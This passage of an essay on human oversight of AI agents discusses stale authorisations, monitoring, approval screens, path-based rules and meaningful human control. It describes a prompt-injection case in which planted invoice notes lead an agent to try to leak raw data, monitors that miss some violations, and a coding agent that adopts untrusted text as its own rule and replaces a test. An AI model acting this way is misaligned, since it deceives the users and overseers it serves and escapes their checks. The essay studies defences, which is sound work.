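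- Do the specific grounds for this action still hold, even if the agent's general authority has not changed?
- Can the system check and act in one step, so that a change cannot come between the two?

Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose owner allowed it to trade by itself after an evaluation in calm markets. The market then becomes extremely unstable. The evaluation is still accurate for calm markets, but it does not apply to the new conditions, so it no longer justifies the same freedom. The system lowers the agent's trading limit or restricts it to making recommendations, even though neither the agent nor any policy has changed.

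The system tracks this by numbering each version of the agent's authority. Suppose it allows an order under version 41 and queues it. While the order waits, the trading limit falls and version 42 begins. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would send the order, but one that compares version numbers would reject it, and the agent would have to apply again under version 42. The first question was answered correctly when the order entered the queue, but the program rejects the order because of the second. The third would matter if the limit had stayed the same but a human approval needed for this one order had lapsed.

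Shajari places this work in the tradition of usage control, but the system re-examines how much freedom the agent should have given the current evidence, rather than only whether a particular use may continue, as in Park and Sandhu. The system can raise or lower that freedom, up to a ceiling the owner sets.

The evidence comes from a single prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype rejected orders with an old version number before they reached the broker, but the tests did not cover the fourth question, which would arise with a real exchange. Version 42 begins only if the system detects the market disturbance.

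### An old grant and a changed system

Unlike the trading agent, which stayed the same while the world changed, many agents can change after somebody has authorised them, because they keep memories, acquire tools and rewrite their own instructions. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent with permission to find out why a test is failing. The agent saves some untrusted text as a general rule for itself, replaces a local test with one that uses the network, and hands the next stage to a second agent that publishes software. If the original permission still applies after these changes, the user has in effect authorised a system they never evaluated.

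Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change that can make a permission stale. They include new instructions or a new model, new tools, delegation to another agent, outside text that becomes part of the agent's memory, and a new phase of the task. An agent that moves from editing code to publishing it, for example, may itself be unchanged, but its next action has consequences that the previous ones lacked.

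Their proposal has two parts, both fixed when the user grants the permission. One is a list of the changes that the permission survives. A user might accept new memories but not a switch to another company's model, and a change outside the list suspends the permission even if the agent is asking for nothing dangerous. The other is a ceiling on what the agent may ever do:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling.

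The symbol ∩ means that only what appears in both sets counts. The agent's authority can shrink at any time. It can grow if the agent meets conditions that the user has set, such as passing tests, but never beyond the ceiling. Without that limit, an agent that produces its own test results would be helping to justify its own increase in authority. Zhang and Zhang prove that, with the ceiling in place, no change in the agent can produce an effect outside it, provided that every protected action passes through a monitor that the agent cannot alter and that correctly judges what each action can do.

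The proviso about the monitor is hard to meet, because a changed tool may do more than its name suggests. The ceiling also limits only the agent's effects. If the user allowed payments of up to €1,000, a badly altered agent could still make foolish payments of €900. The list of permitted changes is meant to catch such an agent, but it will work only if the user foresaw the kind of change that mattered.

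### Limits fixed in advance

All these methods need a signal that something has changed. A weapon may have no communications link, and its sensors may not detect that a building has changed hands. Before activation, a commander can instead set limits that hold even if nobody notices a change.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that an autonomous weapon selects its exact target after the human decision, so the attack is lawful only if the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings remain true until the weapon applies force. Some assumptions last longer than others. A warship, for example, will still be a military target in an hour, but a house occupied by enemy soldiers stops being one when they leave,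 and civilians may move in next door. The more time passes after activation, the less the user can generally predict about the consequences, though how much less depends on the weapon and where it is operating.

Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommend limits on the weapon's targets, area and period of operation. The ICRC has since asked states to put such limits into a new treaty, and ICRC (2026) adds a limit on the scale of use. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, the limits are partly meant to make human judgement possible in relation to a specific attack.

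The harbour patrol shows how the limits differ. A time limit of 16:00 would have ended the patrol when the duty officer went home, before dark and before the fishing fleet returned. A smaller area could have kept the boats away from the fleet's route. A limit on targets could have excluded small vessels, and a limit on scale could have sent the boats home after two encounters. Any of these limits might have prevented the confrontation at 20:00, even if no message reached the boats.

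But the officer could choose these limits well only because sunset and the fleet's return were predictable. If the navy unexpectedly reopened the water at noon, a patrol limited to 16:00 would spend four hours acting on a closure that no longer existed. A long patrol therefore needs both a time limit, which caps how long an approval can be out of date, and a way to cancel the approval, which can end it at once if the news gets through. Boulanin and colleagues similarly want people to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off wherever circumstances could change after activation, which in their view is nearly everywhere. They doubt that limits on the weapon alone would be enough in most fighting. At best, such limits can support the judgements that the law requires of people, but they cannot replace them.

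### How long before somebody should look

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) offers a formula for how long the time limit on an authorisation should be when a system's quality declines gradually, for example because its work slowly becomes different from the work it learned on.

The model starts with a margin B, the distance between the system's present quality and the lowest acceptable quality. In one of Azevedo's examples, a group of programs that write and check software can get at most about 86% of its output right, and its owner requires 75%. Subtracting 4.6 percentage points for the complexity of the process leaves a margin of 6.4 points, or 0.064.

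Quality then drifts downwards at an average rate m, with random ups and downs of size v:

dq = −m dt + v dW.

Here q is quality, t is time and W is a random walk that tends neither up nor down. The system fails when q first reaches the acceptable minimum. The average time until this happens is

mean = B/m.

The random movements do not affect the mean, but they spread the failures out. Azevedo notes this without giving a formula for the spread. The standard result for a random walk of this kind is

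variance = Bv²/m³.

A system might have a margin of 0.05, a drift of 0.005 a day and noise of 0.02 per square-root day. Noise is measured per square-root day because random movements partly cancel out, so their combined size grows with the square root of time. The mean time to failure is 0.05/0.005 = 10 days. The variance is 0.05 × 0.02²/0.005³ = 160, which gives a standard deviation of about 12.6 days.

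The standard deviation is larger than the mean because a few systems last for weeks and pull up the mean, while many fail early. A tenth first fall below the acceptable level before the end of day 2, half by about day 6, and about 70% before day 10. Azevedo derives a minimum frequency of human intervention from the mean, which here would be one review every 10 days. In the model, that review comes too late in most runs. An owner who wanted a 90% chance of reviewing the system before it first falls below that level would have to do so after about a day and a half.

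These numbers are only as accurate as the estimates of drift and noise, which an owner has to infer from past records. Azevedo tested the formula on simulations built from the same assumptions. Doubling the drift halved the time, as expected, but the formula overestimated the simulated times by about 20%, which is another reason to look early. The model also assumes a gradual decline, so it does not account for a sudden event such as the reopening of the harbour.

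Owners can also use the wrong measure of quality. In the software example, one stage got 62% of its work right by itself and 90% after correction. If its owner records only the second figure, extra work by the correctors can hide a steady decline in the system's own output. Azevedo advises recording both figures and basing decisions about autonomy on the first.

### Current permission without judgement

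If the revised insurance estimate had been $4,900 instead of $7,200, the controller would have cancelled the allowance, applied the rules to the new amount, issued a new allowance and released the payment. The permission would have been current throughout, but no person would have looked at either figure. The method doesn't require a person to look, since an authorised agent can give the approval and software does the rest. Similarly, the trading agent could lose its freedom during a crisis and regain it afterwards while its owner was asleep.

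For a small insurance claim this may be enough, because people exercised their judgement when they wrote the rule. It is much less satisfactory for force against a vessel. The harbour boats could have an unexpired time limit, an up-to-date closure order and unaltered software without anyone having considered whether this vessel was a threat or a fishing boat with a broken radio. On a decision-point account, the decision would be missing. On a sustained-control account, the devices would count for more, because they make the boats respond when the navy's reasons change. But the boats respond only to reasons that somebody thought of beforehand and put in a form that software can check. As Bhadane and colleagues admit, their controller cannot enforce a rule that nobody has encoded or tell whether a well-documented professional judgement was right.

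Sending the case to a person is not enough either. If the relief officer presses "yes" without looking, the system records a new approval with current grounds, and that approval will pass every later check. The checks also miss cases where all the grounds still hold but the actions together cause harm, as with the forty payments that empty the account.

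## Judging many permitted actions together

A running total would catch the forty payments that empty the company's account. Other harms build up from many acceptable actions but have no obvious total to track. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe the head of a university research group who lets a software agent manage her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines those it classifies as unimportant, handling dozens of items an hour.

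Suppose an AI system manages the calendar of the head of a research group, and has a good reason for each meeting it declines in a week. She may be busy at that hour, the sender may be a stranger, or the topic may be marginal. But students who need supervision tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar, so most of the requests it declines are from students. The head of the group cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she can't see it from any single refusal.

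Suppose that 20 students and 40 other people ask for a meeting, and the agent declines 14 of the students (70%) and 10 of the others (25%). The head of the group could review all 24 refusals, agree with each, and still not know either percentage, because she would also need to see the 36 requests that the agent accepted.

Baum and colleagues conclude that neither of the usual kinds of review works here. If she approved each refusal in advance, she would be doing the secretary's job again. If she looked only at overall patterns, she would find out too late, and the patterns would be too coarse to reflect what she cares about. Their objection to reviewing patterns is a little strong, since a weekly table of refusals by type of sender would have shown the problem, although somebody would have had to choose to count refusals that way.

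### Can the whole be wrong if no part is?

Even if every refusal was right, the week as a whole may not have been. Lawyers have debated the same question about air strikes. In *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) considered attacks on military targets that also harm civilians. They suggested that a series of attacks of doubtful legality may break the law through its cumulative effect, even if no single attack is clearly illegal. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor held that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely by accumulating. It read the judges as calling for an overall comparison of civilian deaths with the goals of the campaign. The committee counted about 500 civilian deaths in a campaign with 10,484 strike sorties. In its view, these figures did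 not suggest that NATO had aimed to cause heavy civilian casualties.

The judges were discussing doubtful attacks, while the committee was discussing attacks it took to be lawful, so they disagree less than they seem to. A commander who makes twenty close calls and decides every time to attack is probably misjudging some of them, and the series is better evidence of this than any one attack. Similarly, if the secretary agent decides every close call between a student and a journalist in the journalist's favor, it is probably giving students too little weight, even though each call was defensible.

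The committee also said it could not settle in general what period and area to add up the harm over. The same question applies to the harbour patrol. A navy could judge its boats' conduct by the encounter, the day or the fishing season, and a pattern of stopping only small boats might appear only over a whole season.

Philosophers disagree about whether a set of acts can be wrong in itself. In Derek Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers, as the New Statesman describes it, a thousand torturers each press a button that turns up a thousand pain-giving instruments by one notch. The victims end up in severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit at first thought that we have to appeal to what the torturers do together. In a later draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he retracted this and argued that we never need to. This disagreement matters less for a software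 agent, because one person set up the agent that made all the refusals. Either way, the head of the group can ask whether it was wise to always give earlier bookings priority, which was a single decision with its own effects.

### Local and cumulative violations

The pattern is easier to define when someone has said in advance what must not happen. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. One supplier's note contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The agent may use email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the email would send the raw rows, which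 the user had ruled out.

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if a reviewer can recognise it from the proposed action and its details alone, as with a transfer to a forbidden recipient. They call it cumulative if the reviewer must also relate the action to earlier steps. The email to the auditor is cumulative because the problem lies in how the agent made the attachment.

To find out what a reviewer needs to see, they recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total. The first screen had only a short description of the action, like an ordinary approval prompt. The second added the action's exact details. The third added the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The fourth contained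 the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and put their combined consequence in a sentence above the buttons. For the invoices, the sentence stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor, but not that this broke the restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
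| Ordinary prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The effect of the last step, which only rearranged the facts, is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this step reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. The interval includes zero, and they did not preregister the analysis, so they call it exploratory.

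Stating the consequence did not clearly help more with cumulative violations than with local ones, as it should if it works by saving people from piecing together the history. Unsafe approvals fell from 29 to 22 of 80 for cumulative violations and from 10 to 7 of 40 for local ones, a similar drop in percentage points. For violations that depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen. These groups are small and overlap, but one sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others before it was sent out.

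Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were probably also more alert than a real reviewer would be, because half of what they saw was unsafe and the session lasted about 20 minutes. (Reviewers tend to become less careful when nearly every request is harmless.)

The screen also depends on a program that works out the consequence. The statements in the study were correct by design, and Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring program separately on 120 scripted cases in which an action would break the user's restriction. It detected 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence for the other six. The complete program caught 69 of the 80 cumulative cases, but only 16 without its record of earlier steps. When the program misses a violation, the reviewer sees a clear, well-organised screen that leaves out the problem, which may be worse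 than a messy log. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every statement on the screen to link to the events behind it, and they recommend testing whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

### Rules over a path of actions

Software can also check a sequence of actions without showing it to anyone. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and to send email outside the company. Both permissions are ordinary, but together they let the agent leak the database. Ordinary access control cannot distinguish a leak from normal work because it usually doesn't take the agent's earlier actions into account.

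Kaptein and colleagues define a rule as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here A is the agent, P is its path so far (the list of steps it has completed), s* is the action it wants to take next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Access control is the special case that ignores P and Σ. A simple rule against leaking customer data could be:

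π = 1 if s* is an external email and P contains a read of the customer database; otherwise π = 0.

If the company blocks any action with π = 1, the rule works as follows.

| Path so far | Next action | π | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read database | 0 | Allowed |
| Nothing | External email | 0 | Allowed |
| External email | Read database | 0 | Allowed |
| Read database | External email | 1 | Blocked |

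The rule permits the agent to read the database and to send external email, but not to send external email after reading the database. Sending the email first is harmless, because it cannot contain data that the agent has not yet read. But once the agent has read the database, the rule blocks every external email, including one that only confirms a lunch. The monitor in the invoice example is more selective, because it tracks which data went into which file.

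A company could also relax the rule by allowing the email if a person has approved it. A similar rule from Kaptein and colleagues blocks a high-risk agent's external action unless the path contains a human approval. As they state it, any approval on the path is enough, so approving one email would also allow the next. The rule would have to tie each approval to a particular message, and to that message's current contents so that an approval given before an edit no longer counts.

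The shared record Σ covers harm that doesn't appear in any single agent's path. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then hands a task to a trading agent, each may have acted within its own permissions. Only a record covering both agents will show that deal information could have reached the trading side.

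Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework without experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a system. Other researchers have tested similar rules. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had agreed to only a limited total amount of disclosure. Without a guard, the model exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every step was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task made little difference (20 of 60). A guard that kept a running total reduced the number to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. This mostly confirms that the guard works as designed, but it also shows that checking each step more closely did not remove the need to track the total.

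An agent that does many kinds of work would need different rules for each task. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write these rules from the user's request before the agent starts. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the rule would require the agent to list the transactions first, and then let it send money only to a sender and in an amount on that list. The model that writes the rule never sees emails or web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. Even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, these rules would block 62–85% of the attacks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks. That is about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools would block.

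Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that generally no rule allows only appropriate sequences of actions, and that a vague request produces a permissive rule. "Manage my correspondence" is very vague, so a rule derived from it would presumably let the secretary agent decline any meeting.

Rules that score one action at a time can also miss a slow change. If the company intervenes when an action scores 0.5 or more, a hundred actions that each score 0.05 will never trigger intervention unless a rule counts them. Kaptein and colleagues list this drift among their unsolved problems. They suggest comparing an agent's scores across many runs, which requires knowing its normal scores and how large a change matters.

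### When one run is not enough

Some faults do not show up in a complete record of one run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell other people when its user is free, but must not let the reasons for the user's other appointments affect which times it offers. In one run, a busy hour is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, identical except that the busy hour is a confidential job interview, it offers slot 11. Both slots are free, so each offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference suggests that the reason for the appointment influenced the offer. A colleague who knew the assistant's habits could then learn something about the appointment from the slot offered.

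The requirement is that for any two runs a and b,

if r(a) = r(b) and f(a) = f(b), then d(a) = d(b),

where r is the request, f is the list of free and busy hours, and d is what the assistant discloses. A single run always meets this requirement, because it agrees with itself. Therefore a checker that sees one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, can never raise an alarm at all. This holds however intelligent the checker is. A designer can accept false alarms, compare runs, or keep the reasons from the assistant while it writes the offer.

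Pandey and colleagues tried this with nine language models as judges. When the models saw one action at a time, eight never objected in 30 trials and the ninth objected in three. This was expected, since a single action does not contain the evidence. When the same models saw both runs, eight identified the problem in all 30 trials and the ninth in 17. However, a difference between two runs does not prove a leak, because an assistant that picks slots at random would also produce a difference. Showing that the reason caused the difference takes many runs, and even then the conclusion is probabilistic. The fault may also be rare in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one model they audited for it, did not show it in 80 runs.

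This kind of comparison could show whether the secretary agent is biased against students. The head of the group could give it the same request twice, once from a student and once from a journalist. In Baum and colleagues' example, she would probably find no bias. The agent turns students away because they ask late, and it would turn away a late journalist too, but the students still go without supervision.

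### Patterns that nobody had forbidden

Someone who holds a decision-point account could accept all this and reply that reviewers need better information. In the invoice case, this is largely right. The user had stated a restriction, the harm would happen all at once when the file left, and a single refusal would prevent it. A screen that connects the file with the restriction gives the reviewer information that an ordinary prompt leaves out, and the study suggests that this helps a good deal.

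But this case suits software for the same reasons it suits a well-informed reviewer. Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions without human review. For one agent, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. With the best screen, the volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, though they faced different cases, so the results are not directly comparable. People seem more useful where the monitor lacks the evidence to decide, and Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to them.

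The week of declined meetings is different because nobody had told the agent how many students it must accept, so the screen had no restriction to show. The harm also grew with each refusal, and no final action completed it. If the screen had shown "This is the fourteenth student declined this week" on Friday, the head of the group could have accepted that student, but the agent would already have declined thirteen others. The screen would have shown this message only if someone had thought to count students. A designer could just as well count refusals by time of day, topic or length of message, and most of these counts would reveal patterns that don't matter.

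Somebody therefore has to look at the record afterwards without knowing exactly what to look for. Software can help. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads large numbers of agents' records and develops its own categories as it goes, as some social scientists do with interviews. On six collections of records, it found 73–91% of the types of failure that people had listed, and some they had not. Such a program might report that the refusals cluster on students, but the head of the group still has to judge whether this is wrong.

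She may not have known it herself. Baum and colleagues point out that reading the record can show people commitments they hold but have never written down, including the distal reasons, such as a supervisor's duties, that underlie many separate actions. Once she sees the pattern, she can add an instruction, such as that every student who asks must get a meeting within five working days. A refusal that leaves a student without a meeting in that time is then a cumulative violation, which a rule over the agent's path or a better approval screen can catch. She can also have the agent call her when refusals to students start to rise. All this depends on her reading the record, and Baum and colleagues warn that regular inspections can become a ritual that satisfies an auditor without changing anything.

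Inspection also works better for harms that can be undone, such as the students' missed meetings, which can still be held a week late. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the same agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to six people, each time because the correspondent had a good reason to see it, until confidential work has spread further than the head of the group would have allowed. Inspection would let her stop further copies but not recover those already sent. For actions that nobody can undo, she would need to set a limit before the agent starts, even if she can only roughly guess what she will mind.

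## Directing a system through reasons and standing instructions

Standing instructions are purposes, limits and conditions for calling a human, set in advance and applied to many later actions. Suppose the head of the group writes on Monday that unpublished manuscripts must stay inside the project. On Thursday, while she is on a plane, her agent turns down a request for one. It seems natural to say that she controlled the refusal, even though she didn't know about it.

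The best-known theory of why this could be right comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) bases the theory on an older one about when people are responsible for their own actions.

### Guidance control

The older theory is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of "guidance control" (1998). They held that people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons, meaning that they would usually notice and act on a strong reason to do something else. The process must also be their own rather than, for example, the product of brainwashing. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in trouble across the street, know that they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. They would stay indoors however good the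 reason for going out, so they lack guidance control over staying in.

For Fischer and Ravizza, control depends on a process that responds to reasons. It does not require people to deliberate at the moment they act, or to have a special freedom from cause and effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that part of this process can run through a machine. They treat a weapon or a car, its displays, its operators and the rules the operators work under as parts of the process by which people act, and apply Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to the whole. Responding to reasons becomes tracking, and ownership becomes tracing, the condition about who can answer for the system.

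### The tracking test

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and go to the kitchen for coffee. When you come back, Federer is serving for the match, so you switch off the television and conclude that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Play later resumes and Federer does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know that he had won, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

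The same test works for actions. In simplified form, a system's action A tracks a reason R if:

- the system would do A if R held, and
- the system would not do A if R did not hold.

Both conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record cannot establish that they are met. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs very reliably, but it relied on the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs it was trained on. It would have classified a husky in a snowy field as a wolf.

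To pass the test, a weapon must represent the facts correctly, for instance by detecting children at the target only if children are there. Because a weapon could detect the children perfectly and attack anyway, it must also respond to what those facts mean for the people who deploy it, by breaking off the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection and let each field set its own threshold. A care robot, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. This is reasonable, but it means that an engineer cannot use the test alone to decide whether a car that stops for 99.9% of pedestrians is under control.

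A system can pass the test with nobody at the controls, because the test does not depend on where the human is. A driverless car that cannot cope with cyclists might pass if planners give it a separate lane, because it would then never face the situations it handles badly. A system can also fail with a person present, for example if that person presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, whether or not there is a good reason to attack.

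This puts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven between two positions on weapons. Peter Asaro and others hold that somebody must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that nobody needs to be involved at that stage if the commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decided to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control an event from a distance in time and space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, and they thought the robots of 2018 would fail the test on most battlefields. To pass, a robot would have to distinguish civilians both from combatants and from civilians who appear to have joined the fighting.

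### A car that obeyed its driver

In 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. The car was in its "autopilot" mode, which steers and brakes by itself but requires the driver to stay alert and take over when necessary. Its sensors had not recognised the lorry. According to the company, the driver had not been monitoring the car properly, despite several warnings to take the wheel.

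Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, ask whether such a car tracks its driver's reasons. It tracks proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, very well. It steers right when the driver means to steer right, slows down when the driver brakes, and switches in and out of automatic mode on request. But the driver also intended to arrive safely, which is a distal reason that stands behind the whole journey and all the small manoeuvres in it. The car did not respond to this reason when it failed to detect the lorry. It had already failed to respond to it before then, because it could not detect that the driver was in no position to take over. A better-designed car would have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored the warnings.

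Proximal and distal reasons are the two ends of a scale. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, which is the most proximal reason, but also to get home, to go to bed early, and to do well at work the next day. More distal still are reasons that belong to other people or to society, such as traffic law. Distal reasons are usually earlier and more complex than proximal ones, but what makes a reason proximal or distal is only its position relative to the others. A vehicle on Mars might obey an order to steer away from a crater about 14 minutes after it was sent, and the order would still be the vehicle's most proximal reason.

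More automation can therefore mean more human control, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out. A car that detected the driver's inattention and stopped would have served his purpose better, with less effort from him. Someone with a decision-point account would find this odd, since the stop would be one more action that nobody had authorised, but it is hard to see what the driver would have lost in this case.

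Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest two rules that a future car might follow:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

Two invented drivers illustrate the rules. Lucy dislikes automation and is driving home by hand in thick fog. She is about to hit a wrecked car that she cannot see. Her car cuts the engine and steers around the wreck, because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her own plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and accelerates. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest, because the legal duty to help accident victims is more distal than his plan to go home.

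Suppose a driver plans to be home by six, and a child runs into the road. Braking conflicts with the plan, and because the plan is more distal, rule 1 taken literally would forbid braking. To avoid this, the car would have to start from the most distal reasons. The duty not to hit people would then override the plan to be on time, and the plan would no longer count against braking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rules only as an example, and add that other policies could give drivers more freedom.

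A car would need a good deal of intelligence to recognise such conflicts. They reply that the "system" includes people, roads and institutions, so the car does not have to understand every reason by itself. This is a fair answer to the technical worry, but it makes it harder to say who is in control, because Lucy's car carried out her plan, while John's car overruled him on behalf of other people.

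### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons are relevant. The reasons may belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator, as long as they are human. They may even be bad. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, the weapon is under the commander's control. On this account, control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

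In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. It can mean motivating reasons, which are whatever moves someone to act, or normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Most writers on tracking describe reasons as intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake because the theory's appeal comes from guidance control, which is about responding to good reasons. A drug addict acts on a strong motive but lacks control, because the facts that count against taking the drug make no difference to what the addict does.

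The distinction matters for the harbour patrol if the navy has reopened the water but the relief officer has not heard. Boats that follow what the officer has in mind will keep stopping vessels, while boats that respond to the facts will let them through. Veluwenkamp's reading gives the better answer here, but it fits the unlawful attack less well. If no good reason supports the attack, a weapon that carries it out is not responding to normative reasons, and so is not under meaningful control, even though it did exactly what the commander wanted. Anyone who adopts Veluwenkamp's reading has to give up that example or explain it another way.

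Veluwenkamp also sees a problem with using tracking to find out who is in control. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every moral reason is a reason for everybody. If the fact that braking would save a life is a reason for the driver to want the car to brake, it is equally a reason for the designer. So even if we know that the car responds to this fact, we don't know whose reasons it is tracking. Defenders of the theory could reject such moral theories, but this would be a drawback because many people hold them. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would need a new argument for the theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to identify the responsible people, and tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right reasons.

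Baum and colleagues defend the link between tracking and particular people by arguing that reasons attach to roles. The head of the research group has a reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, even if the duty ultimately rests on values that everybody shares. An agent that responds to this reason is tracking her reasons in particular. Baum and colleagues accept that their answer covers only cases where somebody occupies such a role. That is enough for a personal assistant but helps little with John's car, because drivers, manufacturers, legislators and accident victims all have recognisable roles, and somebody still has to decide which of them takes priority.

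### Reasons that do not settle the answer

Even when it is clear whose reasons count, those reasons may not favour a single action. Kozlovski (2025) calls this "underdetermination" and argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that it is a problem for both tracking and tracing.

Suppose the head of the group has one free hour on Friday. A doctoral student wants to discuss a chapter, and a collaborator wants to plan an experiment. Neither meeting seems better than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, a small advantage would settle the matter, but the collaborator offering to come to her office doesn't seem to settle it. The reasons can therefore change slightly without changing what the agent ought to do. The tracking test gives no guidance here, because the agent would be acting on good reasons whichever meeting it picked. Yet an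 agent that picked the collaborator every Friday would be setting a policy that nobody had chosen.

Baum and colleagues have a partial answer. When the head of the group finds such a case in the agent's record, she can write down any preference it reveals. If she is really undecided, she can choose a policy, which gives the agent a new reason. She could also have the agent ask her each time. All these remedies lend some support to decision-point accounts, because when the reasons don't settle a case, the outcome reflects her will only if she decides at some point.

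### Four kinds of instruction

Baum and colleagues turn the tracking of distal reasons into a working method, which they call anticipatory oversight. The person in charge writes down the terms on which the agent is to act, and revises them in the light of what it does. These terms have four kinds of content. For the secretary agent they might include:

- **Purposes**, which say what the agent is for and which aims come first: "Keep my correspondence moving, but put supervision before publicity."
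- **Boundaries**, which say which actions, tools, data and people are off limits: "Never send an unpublished manuscript outside the project."
- **Considerations**, which are values and duties to weigh when the rules do not settle a case: "Students who write at short notice often need help the most."
- **Conditions for calling a human**, such as uncertainty, high stakes or a worrying pattern: "Ask me once you have declined three students in a week."

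Such a document differs from a list of permissions because it includes considerations. For example, a rule to decline unsolicited media requests is usually sensible, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. Nobody can list every such exception in advance, so Baum and colleagues want the agent to have the reasons behind a rule as well as the rule itself. The proposal relies heavily on the agent's judgement. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from a noisy context.

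A human secretary would learn much of this without a document, because new employees pick up what matters from colleagues, and a manager can ask whether they see why a task is important. Baum and colleagues do not think people can count on this with an agent, so they want the reasons in writing. The head of the group already has many of these reasons from her job, such as her duties to students and her university's rules on confidentiality. But her roles can conflict. If a student urgently needs her time on the day a report to her funder is due, she has to specify in the instructions which comes first, or tell the agent to ask.

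The instructions then go through a loop:

1. She specifies them, perhaps trying out a draft on simulated cases.
2. The agent runs. Its training and separate software limits keep it within the instructions, and it calls her when one of the conditions is met.
3. She inspects the record for duties she had forgotten to mention, cases the instructions left open, and actions to which other people could reasonably object.
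4. She revises the instructions, and the agent runs again.

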